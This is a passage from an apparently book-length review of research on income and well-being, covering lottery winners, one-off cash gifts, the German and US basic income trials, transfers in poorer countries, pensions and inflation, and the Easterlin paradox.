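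Chance is a better explanation. If the true effect on mental health were 0.044 SD per $100,000, the most that the Swedish data allow, each of the three studies that found significant gains would have had only a 5 to 7% chance of detecting it, little better than the test's 5% false-positive rate. A study that weak can reach significance only by overestimating the effect at least fivefold, and 15 to 45% of its significant results would have the wrong sign. The British data and Lindahl's also don't record which lottery people had played, so the researchers couldn't compare players who had the same odds. The Dutch data allow that comparison, but they contain few large prizes, so the margin of error includes both a sizeable gain and a sizeable loss.

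### A gift of $10,000

Lottery studies mostly come from rich countries. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, studied an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave 200 people $10,000 each. The TED organisation recruited the recipients through Twitter and other platforms. Of the 200, 97 lived in Indonesia, Kenya or Brazil, and 103 in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. They had to spend the money within three months. A control group of 100 people got nothing.

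By the end of those three months, recipients' well-being had risen 0.44 points more than the control group's, according to a later analysis of the same experiment, *How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life* (Stenlund, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The score combines life satisfaction with good and bad feelings, and one point is roughly one standard deviation. The gain was still there three months after the spending period ended.

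Recipients in the poorer countries gained three times as much happiness as those in the richer ones. Within the same country, people on $10,000 a year gained twice as much as people on $100,000, according to the newspaper column *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* Dwyer and Dunn detected a gain at household incomes of up to $123,000.

The gain in well-being shrinks with income more slowly than the usual logarithmic curve predicts. The gift doubles a year's income for someone on $10,000 and adds 10% for someone on $100,000. If well-being followed the logarithm of that year's income, the poorer person would gain about seven times as much as the richer one, but the actual gain was only twice as large. Perhaps well-off recipients enjoyed something besides the extra income, such as the surprise or the freedom to spend a large sum on things they wouldn't normally buy.

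Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, praise the experiment but question the phrase "three times". That ratio assumes that every step on the scale represents an equal change in happiness. If happy people are reluctant to give the top scores, they will report a smaller rise even when their happiness increases just as much. Their instinct is still that the finding is correct, and its direction agrees with most other evidence, so the exact ratio is more doubtful than the direction.

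Another limitation is that the recipients were active on Twitter and spoke English, and 85% had a degree, so the Kenyans and Indonesians among them were unlike most people in their countries. Unlike the Swedish winners, the recipients also knew that researchers were asking about a gift they had just received, and gratitude may have led them to overstate their happiness.

Stenlund and colleagues found that what people bought seemed to matter about as much as getting the money. The fifth of recipients who were happiest with their purchases gained 0.47 points more than the fifth who were least happy. Donations, gifts, experiences, education and personal care brought the most happiness. Paying off debt brought less happiness in the richer countries than in the poorer ones. Spending wasn't randomly assigned, though, and people whose lives were already improving may have enjoyed every purchase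 more.

The $10,000 gift had about twelve times the effect that $100,000 had on Swedish lottery winners years later. Differences in the people, questions and circumstances must account for some of that gap. But the gap is also what we would expect if a windfall brings a large early gain that mostly fades and a small gain that lasts. The lottery studies that questioned winners early give this idea little support, since the Dutch winners were no happier after six months and the British winners gained more in the second year than in the first. Testing it would require following the same large group of winners from the month of the win through the next ten years, which no study has yet done.

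### A gift of $500 or $2,000 to poor Americans

If money helps the poorest people most, a smaller gift should also help people in poverty. Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Effective Is (More) Money?* with 5,243 low-income Americans between July 2020 and May 2021. They randomly assigned 1,374 people to receive $500, 699 to receive $2,000 and 3,170 to receive nothing. The median household had an income of about $1,000 a month and no savings, and average debts were around $18,000.

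The researchers surveyed everyone one week, six weeks and 15 weeks after the payment. Before the results were in, they also asked 477 social scientists and policymakers, and 971 members of the public, to predict the results for a reward. The average predictions were gains of 0.16 to 0.65 SD, depending on the outcome.

None of the gains appeared. On an index of psychological well-being that included happiness, loneliness and depression, people who got $500 scored 0.11 standard deviations lower than the control group, and people who got $2,000 scored 0.13 lower. Both groups also reported worse finances and health. The $2,000 group did no better than the $500 group on any index.

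Bank records, which 43% of participants shared, show that the $500 group spent about three-quarters of the gift within two weeks and the $2,000 group more than half. The largest identifiable uses were bills, groceries, transport and housing. Recipients did worse mainly on questions about how they felt about their lives, and no worse than other participants on questions about countable facts, such as dollar amounts or the number of days on which something happened.

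One weakness is that people who got money were more likely to answer the later surveys. At least one survey was answered by 80% of the control group, compared with 90% and 88% of the two recipient groups. If the missing controls were doing especially badly, the comparison makes the gifts look worse than they were. This could explain the apparent harm, but it is unlikely to have hidden a substantial benefit. For the gifts to have helped, the missing recipients would have to have been doing better than the missing controls by 0.4 to 0.7 SD, even though the recipients who answered were doing slightly worse than the controls who answered. Under the most favourable extreme assumptions, the $2,000 gift could have raised psychological well-being by at most 0.16 SD.

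The hint of harm needs explaining, but the lack of measurable benefit is less surprising than the experts thought. For a household on about $12,300 a year, $2,000 adds 16% to one year's income. At the worldwide figure of 0.4 ladder points per unit of log income, that would raise well-being by about 0.06 points, or 0.03 SD, too little for this trial to detect. Two other trials gave poor American households $1,000 during the pandemic, and neither found an average benefit, though one found less hardship among the poorest.

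### Did the money make people think about what they couldn't afford?

Jaroszewicz and colleagues think a windfall can make people feel worse by drawing their attention to their debts. A person with more debts than she can pay may cope by not looking at them too closely. When $2,000 arrives, she has a reason to go through her bills and decide which to pay. She may then discover that she owes more than she thought, and feel worse even though the money has left her better off.

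In their mathematical model of this idea, a person can follow an old repayment plan without checking her debts, or spend time and worry learning their true size and make a better plan. Checking is worth the trouble only if she receives a windfall. If she had been too optimistic about her debts, the bad news can outweigh the pleasure of the money in the short run, even though paying them earlier leaves her better off later. A windfall large enough to cover all her debts would make her feel better at once.

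Several survey answers fit this account. Recipients thought about money more than the control group did. A week after the payment, control participants said they needed another $828 on average to get through the next 30 days. The $500 group said they needed $120 more than that, and the $2,000 group $192 more, although both had just received money. Recipients also felt more burdened by the needs of people outside their household and more stressed about deciding how to spend what they had. When the researchers controlled for such answers, the negative effects shrank and sometimes were no longer statistically significant.

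That last step is weaker than it looks, because the same people reported both their worries and their low well-being in the same surveys, and someone who feels bad for any reason is likely to worry more about bills. The researchers also devised these tests after seeing the results. They considered six other explanations, including that recipients exaggerated their needs in the hope of more money, and found relatively little evidence for any of them. But all the participants had applied to this charity for help, and exaggeration would also show up mainly in questions about feelings.

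Comparing the two gift sizes doesn't support the explanation much either. If people felt worse because the money fell short, $2,000 should have hurt less than $500, and it didn't. That doesn't rule the explanation out, because even $2,000 was only about a ninth of the average debt. The best independent support comes from an experiment that paid off people's medical debts. Mental health didn't improve on average, and it worsened among people who got phone calls drawing their attention to the relief. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would mean giving similar people enough to clear their debts and surveying them for a year or two.

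Jaroszewicz and colleagues strongly suspect that almost anyone offered a choice between nothing, $500 and $2,000 would take the $2,000, even if they knew these results. People want money for practical reasons as well as for how it makes them feel. For example, paying an electricity bill keeps the lights on whether or not it changes their survey scores.

### What people get used to

Raises and promotions are more common than windfalls, and there is some evidence that people adapt more to higher income than to higher job status. *Happiness adaptation to income and to status in an individual panel* (Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch, 2010) followed several thousand Germans from 1984 to 2000. Much of the gain in life satisfaction after a rise in income faded over the next four years. The study found no such fading after a rise in job status.

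This result and the Swedish lottery results seem to conflict because the two studies measure different things. Lottery prizes are large and officially recorded, and winners make them last. The yearly incomes in the German survey contain reporting errors, as in all such studies, and a good year may be followed by a bad one. A raise may also come with longer hours or a harder job. So the German result is weaker evidence about how money affects happiness, though it suggests that people get used to a bigger salary more easily than to their colleagues' respect.

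The clearest example of a gain in well-being that fades comes from housing. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga ran an experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay that gave prefabricated houses to randomly chosen families living in cardboard and tin shacks (described in the Replication Index chapter). The families became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose at first, but that gain disappeared completely within about 28 months.

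Rising aspirations can't easily explain this. If the families had begun to want something grander, we would expect them to have become less satisfied with their houses. More likely, they stopped thinking about their housing when they judged their lives as a whole. Schimmack found something similar among Germans who moved to a new home. For at least five years, they were happier with the new home than they had been with the old one, but their overall life satisfaction hardly changed.

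He concludes that questions about life as a whole give too little weight to things that are good, stable and easy to forget. A house can do a great deal for people's well-being even if they never think about it. When a programme in Mexico replaced dirt floors with concrete, children's health improved, and so did adults' well-being. A mother may not connect her child's good health with the floor. Traffic noise and some other defects go on bothering people because they keep interrupting them.

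Poverty, like noise, seems to be hard to get used to. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Germany over many years. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the poorer they were, and recovered little while they remained poor. People can stop thinking about a new house once they've moved in, but a household that can't cover its costs has to decide every month which bill to leave unpaid. A single payment of $2,000 spares them that decision for only a month or two.

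## What does a fixed income do for the people who receive it?

A monthly payment could spare a poor household that decision while the payments continue. It might also improve well-being more than the same money paid as a lump sum, or than a raise of the same size.

### Why a regular payment might work differently

Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, argue that regular, guaranteed payments are better for well-being than windfalls. A lottery winner has to decide what to do with a large sum and may worry about wasting it, while a monthly payment goes into the household budget like a salary. Each payment also reminds the recipient that she is secure, which might slow hedonic adaptation.

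That last argument is doubtful. If feelings respond more to changes than to steady conditions, the thirtieth payment should please a recipient less than the first. The stronger case for regular payments is that people can plan around them. Someone who will receive $1,000 a month for three years can sign a lease or start a course, and so can someone with $36,000 in the bank, provided she doesn't spend it too soon. The Swedish lottery winners mostly avoided doing so, but the poor Americans who received $2,000 spent most of it quickly.

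Unlike a raise, a fixed income continues when a worker falls ill, loses her job or quits, and she can use part of it to work fewer hours. Its main weakness is that it does not rise with prices.

### Germany: €1,200 a month for people living alone

In August 2020 the German charity Mein Grundeinkommen, which supports basic income, invited applications for three years of monthly payments. More than two million people applied. Bohmann and colleagues limited the trial to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. They left out people on long-term unemployment benefits, because the state would have cut those benefits in response.

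The researchers sorted people with similar answers to a first survey into groups of 32, then drew two recipients at random from each group and one extra from a single group. These 107 people received €1,200 a month, tax-free, from spring 2021 to spring 2024. The 1,580 people in the control group got only small fees for answering surveys. (DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, the research institute's page on the study, gives a total of 122 recipients, paid for by about 140,000 private donors.)

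During the three years, life satisfaction rose by 0.426 SD relative to the control group, mental health by 0.306 SD and purpose by 0.250 SD. The life satisfaction figure combines satisfaction with life in general and with six parts of it, such as health, sleep and income. On the general question alone, the gain was 0.351 SD.

This is more than other evidence would lead us to expect. The average recipient had been living on €1,945 a month, so the payment raised her income by 62%, or 0.48 units of log income. The Swedish lottery study, with its 0.377 SD per unit, predicts a gain in life satisfaction of

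0.377 × 0.48 ≈ 0.18 SD,

and the worldwide comparison of richer and poorer people predicts only about 0.10 SD. The German gain is roughly twice the first prediction and more than three times the second. Its margin of error runs from 0.19 to 0.51 SD, so a true effect close to the Swedish one is just about possible.

The headline figures may be somewhat too high. They are based on each person's change from the start, and the recipients by chance started with slightly lower scores than the control group. Unusually low scores tend to recover partly on their own. Comparing only the two groups' scores during the payments gives gains of 0.335 SD for life satisfaction, 0.237 for mental health and 0.122 for purpose. These figures are probably too low, because they don't account for the recipients' lower starting scores. The gains in life satisfaction and mental health are clear with either method,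 but the gain in purpose could be due to chance with the second.

### What faded and what lasted

The payments raised recipients' satisfaction with their income less as people got used to the money. Six months in, their satisfaction was 0.68 SD higher than the control group's, but by the end of the three years the gap had shrunk to 0.35 SD. Inflation explains little of this decline. German prices rose by around 16% over the period, which cut the buying power of the €1,200 by about a seventh, while the gain in satisfaction fell by about half.

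Most of the other gains held steady, but the gain in work satisfaction grew from almost nothing in the first 18 months to about 0.24 SD in the second half of the trial. Perhaps recipients needed time to find better jobs or finish training.

Bohmann and colleagues surveyed everyone again 6 and 18 months after the last payment. During the payments, the gain on an index of life satisfaction, mental health and purpose had been 0.379 SD. It was 0.331 SD at 6 months and 0.362 SD at 18 months, an average of about 91% of the earlier gain. That percentage is imprecise, because the true gain at 18 months could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.57 SD. Still, the lasting gain is hard to explain if the well-being came only from the monthly cash.

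The researchers think that recipients used the money to change their lives, and that the changes lasted after the payments ended. Recipients spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends than the control group and gave about €89 more a month to charity, family and friends. They also felt more in control of their lives, by 0.32 standard deviations. They may have slept longer, but the size of that difference depends on whether one adjusts for how much people slept at the start.

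The recipients also still had some of the money. They reported saving about €455 more a month than the control group, which adds up to more than €16,000 over 36 months, or eight months of an average recipient's earlier income. Someone with that much in reserve may sleep better for years after the payments stop. The trial can't separate the effect of the savings from that of the friendships and better habits.

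Recipients also kept working. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), Maximilian Kasy, one of the trial's researchers, and Lukas Lehner report almost no effect on employment and a small shift towards part-time work. The state lost about €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance contributions. WU Vienna's press release *Basic Income* (2026) goes too far in presenting the findings as disproving common expectations about basic income. A 30-year-old who knows that her payments will stop in three years has good reason to keep her job, and might choose differently if they lasted for life.

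### The United States: $1,000 a month for poorer households

An American trial with almost ten times as many recipients had a much less encouraging result. Two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 adults from November 2020 to October 2023. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. Their households had about three members and an average income of $29,900 a year.

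*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the first year of a trial, recipients scored higher than the control group on every measure of well-being, including life satisfaction. In the second year the gains were smaller and could have been due to chance. By the end of the trial, recipients scored slightly lower than the control group, though this difference could also have been due to chance.

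In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for mental health. Recipients' stress was almost 0.1 SD lower in the first year, and they had less trouble affording food, but both benefits faded. Over the whole trial, with more weight on the later years, the researchers can rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 SD. They found no gain in physical health either, and added in a later revision that the health of children in recipients' households did not improve.

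Recipients took some of the gain as free time, working one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The share of recipients in the labour market fell by 4.1 percentage points. Most of the freed time went to leisure. For every extra dollar a recipient got, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents.

It's worth working out how large an effect we should have expected. Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group. After the fall in other income, their households were about $8,200 better off, a rise of 27%. At the worldwide rate of 0.4 ladder points per unit of log income, that predicts a gain of

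0.4 × ln(1.27) ≈ 0.10 points,

or about 0.05 SD. A gain that small would be easy to miss in life satisfaction. So the lack of a lasting effect in the United States is less surprising than the large effect in Germany.

Vivalt and colleagues think the fading fits the hedonic treadmill. Miller and colleagues suggest that money trouble may have contributed, because recipients had taken on higher rents and larger monthly debt payments, which they may have struggled to keep up as the cash transfers neared their end. Their savings gave them little protection, since over the three years their assets grew by at most $2,000 more than the control group's, and their debts grew by $1,000 to $2,000 more.

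| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients and controls | 107 and 1,580 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Monthly payment for three years | €1,200 | $1,000 |
| Household at the start | One person | About three people |
| In work at the start | 94% | 58% |
| Payment as a share of earlier household income | About 62% on average | About 40% |
| Life satisfaction | Up 0.351 SD (general question) | Up in the first year, then faded |
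| Mental health | Up 0.306 SD | Up by 0.028 SD at most |
| Employment | No clear change | Down 4.1 percentage points |
| Extra saving | More than a third of the payment | Almost none |

### Why did the results differ?

Chance can't explain the whole gap, because the low end of the German margin of error for mental health, 0.16 SD, is far above the high end of the American one.

Bohmann and colleagues put most weight on who controlled the money. A German living alone could spend all €1,200 as she liked, while an American mother of two had to share $1,000 with her family. They cite a trial in Uganda in which cash did not improve teenage girls' mental health when the girls had to spend it on their families' needs. The American recipients' spending also suggests that they shared the money.

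Household size matters less than the raw comparison suggests, though. A family of three also shares its ordinary income, so the payments should be compared by how much they raised household income, which was 62% in the German trial and 40% in the American one. In log units, the German payment was about one and a half times as large. That might raise a gain of 0.1 SD to 0.15 SD, but it can't produce a gain of 0.35 SD where there would otherwise be none. Any larger effect of living alone would have to come from the freedom to decide, which neither trial varied at random. One could test this by checking whether Americans who lived alone gained more than the others.

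The weaker American safety net seems unlikely to explain why the German and American results differed. Germany has near-universal health insurance, while 29% of the American participants were uninsured and 27% had gone without medical care because of the cost. Illness and debt could have used up the American payments, leaving little for holidays or evenings with friends. But recipients spent only about $20 more a month on medical care than the control group did, a small part of the payments. People who had skipped care because of the cost were also the only subgroup whose health seemed to improve, which suggests that medical need didn't cancel the benefit, though that result could be due to chance.

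The difference in poverty is more puzzling. Bohmann and colleagues note that the Germans gained more than the poorer Americans, the opposite of what we would expect if an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person. This conflicts less with the logarithmic curve than it seems to, because the German payment was the larger percentage rise in income. But the curve also predicts a small lasting gain for the Americans, and their trial found no sign of one.

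Perhaps a payment does the most lasting good when it exceeds what people urgently need. The Germans had jobs and some wealth, and could save a third of the money. Many of the Americans urgently needed every dollar. That explanation would fit the finding that one-off gifts of $500 and $2,000 had no measurable benefit for poor Americans with large debts. But it is a guess made after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit the evidence from poor countries very well.

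The pandemic is a weak explanation, because the two sets of payments overlapped for about two and a half years. But it could help explain why the benefits of the American payments were greatest in the first year, when extra money may have helped most with lost work and food shortages at home.

People in the German control group may have been disappointed, because they knew they could have won €1,200 a month and had lost. The American researchers avoided this problem by offering "$50 per month or more" in their letters, so people in the control group had no reason to feel they had missed out on $1,000.

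If disappointment had produced the German results, the control group's scores should have dropped. Its purpose score did drop, by 0.134 SD, which makes up about half of the measured effect. Its general life satisfaction dropped by 0.076 SD, about a fifth of the effect, and its mental health didn't drop at all. Bohmann and colleagues also compared the control group with similar people in a large national survey and found no sign that its satisfaction had changed unusually. That comparison doesn't cover purpose or mental health. Disappointment may therefore have inflated the result for purpose, but it probably explains little of the gain in life satisfaction.

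Recipients might also have exaggerated their well-being to help the charity paying them, which favours basic income. At the end, they were no more likely than the control group to support basic income, and what they said about their jobs matched official records. These checks make exaggeration less likely but don't rule it out, because recipients could have described their jobs accurately and still overstated their mood out of gratitude.

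The results of other American trials are closer to the American result than to the German one. Miller and colleagues describe a programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for most of a year and improved people's diets but not their mental health. Another paid new mothers $333 a month and did not reduce their stress. In Los Angeles, people who received $1,000 a month for 15 months reported worse mental health than the control group, but they were nearly 40 percentage points more likely to answer the survey, which makes the comparison almost useless. Most of these programmes were smaller or shorter than the German one, so they don't contradict it directly. But the German trial had only 107 recipients, all living alone at the start, so it needs repeating before anyone assumes other people would gain as much.

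Kasy and Lehner note that cash gives people security and more choice, but doesn't by itself give them colleagues, a daily routine or a sense of being useful. Nearly all the German recipients already got these from their jobs. People who have been out of work for years may need those things as much as money, and Kasy and Lehner argue that a guaranteed job could help them more than a basic income.

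### Regular payments in poorer countries

The evidence from poor countries is broader and more consistent. In 2022, McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen combined many studies of cash payments in low- and middle-income countries. According to Bohmann and colleagues' summary, the payments raised life satisfaction by an average of 0.13 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. These gains are modest and well below the German ones, but the estimates are based on far more people.

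*U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash* (Knight, 2026) reproduces the summary of a larger review, which combined 115 studies of 72 programmes that gave people money without conditions. The review also found clear average gains, in ten of thirteen outcomes, including psychological well-being, food security and income. Recipients worked more on average, whereas the Americans worked less. In a village where few people can get a loan, a farmer may need cash before she can open a shop or buy a second cow, either of which would give her more work. Some of these programmes paid a single lump sum, though, so the averages don't isolate the effect of a regular income.

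A trial in rural Kenya directly compares regular payments with lump sums. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years. In other villages, it paid the same daily amount for two years or gave people roughly the two-year total at once. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, who run the study, found during the pandemic that the payments had modestly reduced hunger, illness and depression. By the time of a later analysis, people in all three groups had received about the same amount of money. The lump sums and the 12-year promise had led people to start more businesses, while the two-year payments had much less effect.

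How long the payments were promised for seems to have mattered as much as the monthly amount. People who expected 12 years of payments could pool them or take a risk on a business because they knew more money was coming. The two-year payments were poorly suited to business investment, because each was too small to invest on its own and they ended too soon to rely on. The German and American trials also warrant caution, because three years is closer to the short Kenyan programme than to a lifelong income.

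Pensions are closer to a lifelong income. Several Latin American governments pay them to poor old people who never contributed to a pension fund. Galiani, Gertler and Bando studied one in rural Mexico that started at age 70 and at first reached only smaller communities, so they could compare people just inside and just outside those limits. Recipients' scores on a depression questionnaire fell by 12%. The share doing paid work fell by about a fifth, and many moved into family businesses instead. The same economists found that a similar pension in Peru lowered depression scores by 9%. Being able to stop working for wages may be a large part of the benefit for a 75-year-old labourer.

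### Retirement

Retired people have a fixed income and a lot of time, so studying them can help show how both affect well-being. Simply comparing them with workers is misleading, because retired people are older and many people retire when they fall ill. Researchers therefore study what happens when people reach the age at which they can first draw a state pension, since reaching it prompts many people to retire whatever their health or mood.

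Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans used this method on American data in 2021 and found that retirement raised people's sense of purpose. The gain came mainly from people of lower socioeconomic status who had left jobs they disliked. A warehouse worker who hated his shifts can spend his days gardening or seeing his grandchildren, while a surgeon may give up work she found meaningful. For the retirees who gained most, free time seems to have been worth more than the purpose their jobs gave them. The result might not apply to a 35-year-old who stops working, because most people her age still have jobs and may expect her to have one.

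Those expectations can matter even when nothing else changes. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after and their incomes changed little. The most likely explanation is that they stopped feeling they were failing by not having a job. Kasy and Lehner make a related argument for universal payments, which is that they carry less stigma because everyone gets them. If these explanations are right, the same €1,200 could do more for a person's well-being as a pension or a basic income than as an unemployment benefit.

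### A guaranteed pension or a pot of savings

A retiree with savings can keep them or buy an annuity, a contract under which an insurer pays her a set amount every year until she dies. Suppose she is 65, has $300,000 and earns 2% a year above inflation on it. If she knew she would die at 85, she could spend about $18,300 a year. If she wants the money to last until 95 in case she lives that long, she can spend only about $13,400 a year, 27% less.

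An annuity solves this problem by pooling. The insurer uses the money of people who die early to pay those who live long, so a buyer can spend an amount based on an average lifespan. Before the insurer's costs, that would be somewhere near the higher figure. By the worldwide curve, the difference between $13,400 and $18,300 is worth about

0.4 × ln(18,300 / 13,400) ≈ 0.12 points

on the ladder, about as much as a 37% rise in income would bring. She also no longer has to worry about outliving her savings. In exchange she gives up her reserve. She can't use an annuity to pay for a new roof or leave it to her children.

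Constantijn Panis found in a 2004 study that retired Americans with more guaranteed lifelong income report being more satisfied. But people with good pensions tend to have had steady careers and better health, and people who buy annuities expect to live long. No trial has assigned annuities and savings at random, so it is unclear how much of the difference in satisfaction comes from the guarantee.

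### When prices rise

An annuity or pension that pays the same number of dollars every year removes one risk and leaves another. Take a retired bus driver whose only income is a pension of $20,000 a year that never changes. If prices rise by 3% a year, then after ten years it buys what

20,000 / 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $14,900

would have bought at the start. He has lost about 26% of his real income without any single year in which it fell by more than 3%. On the worldwide curve this goes with a loss of 0.4 × 10 × ln(1.03), or about 0.12 ladder points. After 20 years his pension buys only about $11,100 worth of goods, and the predicted loss doubles.

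These losses in well-being look small, but someone whose income shrinks year after year may feel worse than someone who has always lived on the lower amount. A worker can ask for a raise or look for another job when prices go up, but a retired bus driver of 80 has few ways to earn more. If the loss pushes him into poverty, the German evidence suggests he won't get used to it.

Most people have some protection against inflation. If half of the driver's $20,000 rose with prices, as many state pensions do, his real income would fall by 13% over the ten years instead of 26%. The payments in the three-year trials did not rise with prices. Prices in the United States rose by about 18% during the trials, so the last $1,000 bought roughly what $850 had bought at the start. That loss is too small to explain why the benefits vanished by the second year, but continued inflation would matter a great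 deal for a fixed payment meant to last a lifetime.

A pension that keeps up with prices can still fall behind other people's incomes. Suppose a pension starts at half the average wage, and wages then grow 1.5% a year faster than prices. After 20 years the pensioner can buy as much as she could at the start, but her pension is only 37% of the average wage. Whether she feels worse off depends on whether she judges her income by what it buys or by comparing it with other people's.

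## Do countries become happier as they become richer?

If people judge their incomes mainly by what others have, a country where everyone gets richer together may not become more satisfied. Richard Easterlin raised this possibility in 1974, and economists have argued about it ever since. He had found that Americans' happiness rose for some years and then fell back to about where it started, while incomes kept growing.

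### What the paradox claims

The Easterlin paradox is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but Easterlin and O'Connor write that "the long-term growth rates of happiness and income are not significantly related". They measure happiness by life satisfaction or answers on the Cantril ladder, and income by real GDP per person, which is the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for prices and divided by its population.

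The paradox is the claim that happiness has not risen faster in countries whose economies grew faster. People often take it to mean that happiness never changes, but O'Connor (2026), reviewing the debate in another paper called *The Easterlin Paradox*, points out that happiness has risen in most countries with long records. If the claim is right, a government that raised growth from 2% to 3% a year would have no reason to expect more satisfied citizens in the long run.

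### How economists test it

For each country, Easterlin and O'Connor draw a straight line through the survey averages to find how many points life satisfaction gains or loses per year. They then check whether life satisfaction rose faster in countries where GDP per person grew faster over the same years.

From the early 1980s to 2018, GDP per person grew by 5.7% a year in South Korea, to more than seven times its starting level, and by 0.9% a year in Mexico, to 1.4 times its starting level. Yet life satisfaction rose at similar rates, by 0.027 points a year in South Korea and 0.018 in Mexico, on a scale from 1 to 10.

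Countries differ in many ways, so the test needs dozens of them. Easterlin and O'Connor use 67 countries from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, with an average of 27 years of data but only about five surveys per country. They also use 123 countries from Gallup's polls, with 12 to 15 years of data.

### Why recessions can mislead

Suppose income per person falls from 100 to 95 in a recession and then climbs to 115. Life satisfaction drops from 7.0 to 6.6 as people lose their jobs, then returns to 7.0. An economist with surveys from the whole period finds that income rose by 15% and satisfaction did not change. Another economist, whose surveys begin at the bottom of the recession, finds that income rose by 21% and satisfaction by 0.4 points. She may conclude that growth made people happier, when satisfaction had only returned to its level before the recession.

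Life satisfaction tends to rise and fall with the economy. In the recession of 2007–09, Americans' happiness fell to the lowest level on record, and it improved again in the recovery. Easterlin and O'Connor think falling incomes hurt because people still have the mortgages and other debts they took on in better times. Because life satisfaction follows these ups and downs, they leave out any country with less than 12 years of data.

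Easterlin and O'Connor also exclude 13 former communist countries, including Romania, Slovenia and Ukraine. Surveys there began near the end of the economic collapse of the 1990s or after it, so the data cover only the recovery. In those years GDP per person grew by an average of 5.1% a year, and life satisfaction rose by 0.09 points a year, far faster than elsewhere. Within this group, satisfaction did not rise faster in countries where GDP grew faster. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves less evidence because it removes some of the largest changes in income and satisfaction anywhere.

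### One point in a hundred years

The table shows Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates of how much faster life satisfaction rose for each extra percentage point of annual growth. The last two columns give these estimates in points per unit of log income, with a rough margin of error based on their standard errors.

| Countries | Extra points per year | Years to gain one point | Points per unit of log income | Margin of error |
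|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, without the 13 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| World Values Survey, all 67 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Gallup, without former communist countries | 0.002 | 500 | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Gallup, all 123 | 0.006 | 170 | 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Their largest estimate, for the former communist countries in Gallup's data, is 0.01 points a year. On that estimate, as O'Connor stresses, a country would have to keep its growth rate one percentage point higher for about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point.

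That sounds negligible, but most of the slowness comes from the growth. An extra 1% a year for a century multiplies income by

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7,

which is one unit of log income. At the worldwide rate for individuals, 0.4 ladder points per unit, one point would take 250 years. So an effect of one point per century would be two and a half times as strong as the link between income and well-being among individuals, which both sides accept.

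The support for the paradox comes from the smaller estimates, 0.1 and 0.2 points per unit of log income. Their margins of error include both zero and 0.4, so the test can't distinguish between growth having no effect on life satisfaction and having as large an effect as the comparison of individuals suggests. The longer data are evidence against a larger effect, however. When Oparina and colleagues compared rich and poor countries, they found a difference of about 0.75 points per unit of log income, which is outside the margin of error.

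The Gallup estimate is also sensitive to which countries are included. When Easterlin and O'Connor accept countries with 10 years of data instead of 12, they add eight countries, and the estimate rises from 0.002 to 0.005 and comes close to statistical significance. They think the shorter records reintroduce the effects of booms and slumps. They may be right, but the result for the original 96 countries isn't very secure if adding eight more can more than double it.

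### The case against the paradox

The best-known attack is Stevenson and Wolfers's *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They argue that when data are scarce, not finding a statistically significant effect is weak evidence that there is none, and that economists should ask how large the effect is. They estimate the slope of well-being against log income in three ways: between people in one country, between countries, and within countries over time. The estimates for all three are roughly 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale close to standard deviations, with many near 0.4. If people cared only about their income relative to their fellow citizens', the slope between countries should be much flatter than the slope between people, but the two are similar.

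To study changes over time, Stevenson and Wolfers first look at 89 cases in which the World Values Survey asked people in the same country about happiness in two successive rounds. Happiness and GDP per person moved in the same direction in 62 of them. Life satisfaction and GDP per person did so in 46 of 90 cases, about what chance would produce.

Stevenson and Wolfers blame the order of the questions. In two of the survey's four rounds, interviewers asked about satisfaction with household finances just before life satisfaction. People rate their finances about a point lower than their lives, so thinking about money first may have lowered their life satisfaction answers. In those rounds, the correlation between the two answers rose from about 0.44 to 0.55. A change in question order affects every country in the same round, so they compared countries with one another within each round. In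 that comparison, life satisfaction rose more where GDP had grown more.

In Europe, they found that life satisfaction had risen with GDP in all but one (Belgium) of the nine countries that the Eurobarometer survey has covered since 1973. The European average had looked flat because poorer and less satisfied countries kept joining the European Union. After correcting for this, they found that satisfaction rose by about 0.006 a year while log GDP per person rose by 0.020, a slope of 0.3.

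O'Connor makes a good objection to this kind of calculation: GDP rises almost everywhere over several decades, so anything else that rises will seem related to it. To attribute rising satisfaction to growth, one has to show that satisfaction rose more in the countries that grew more.

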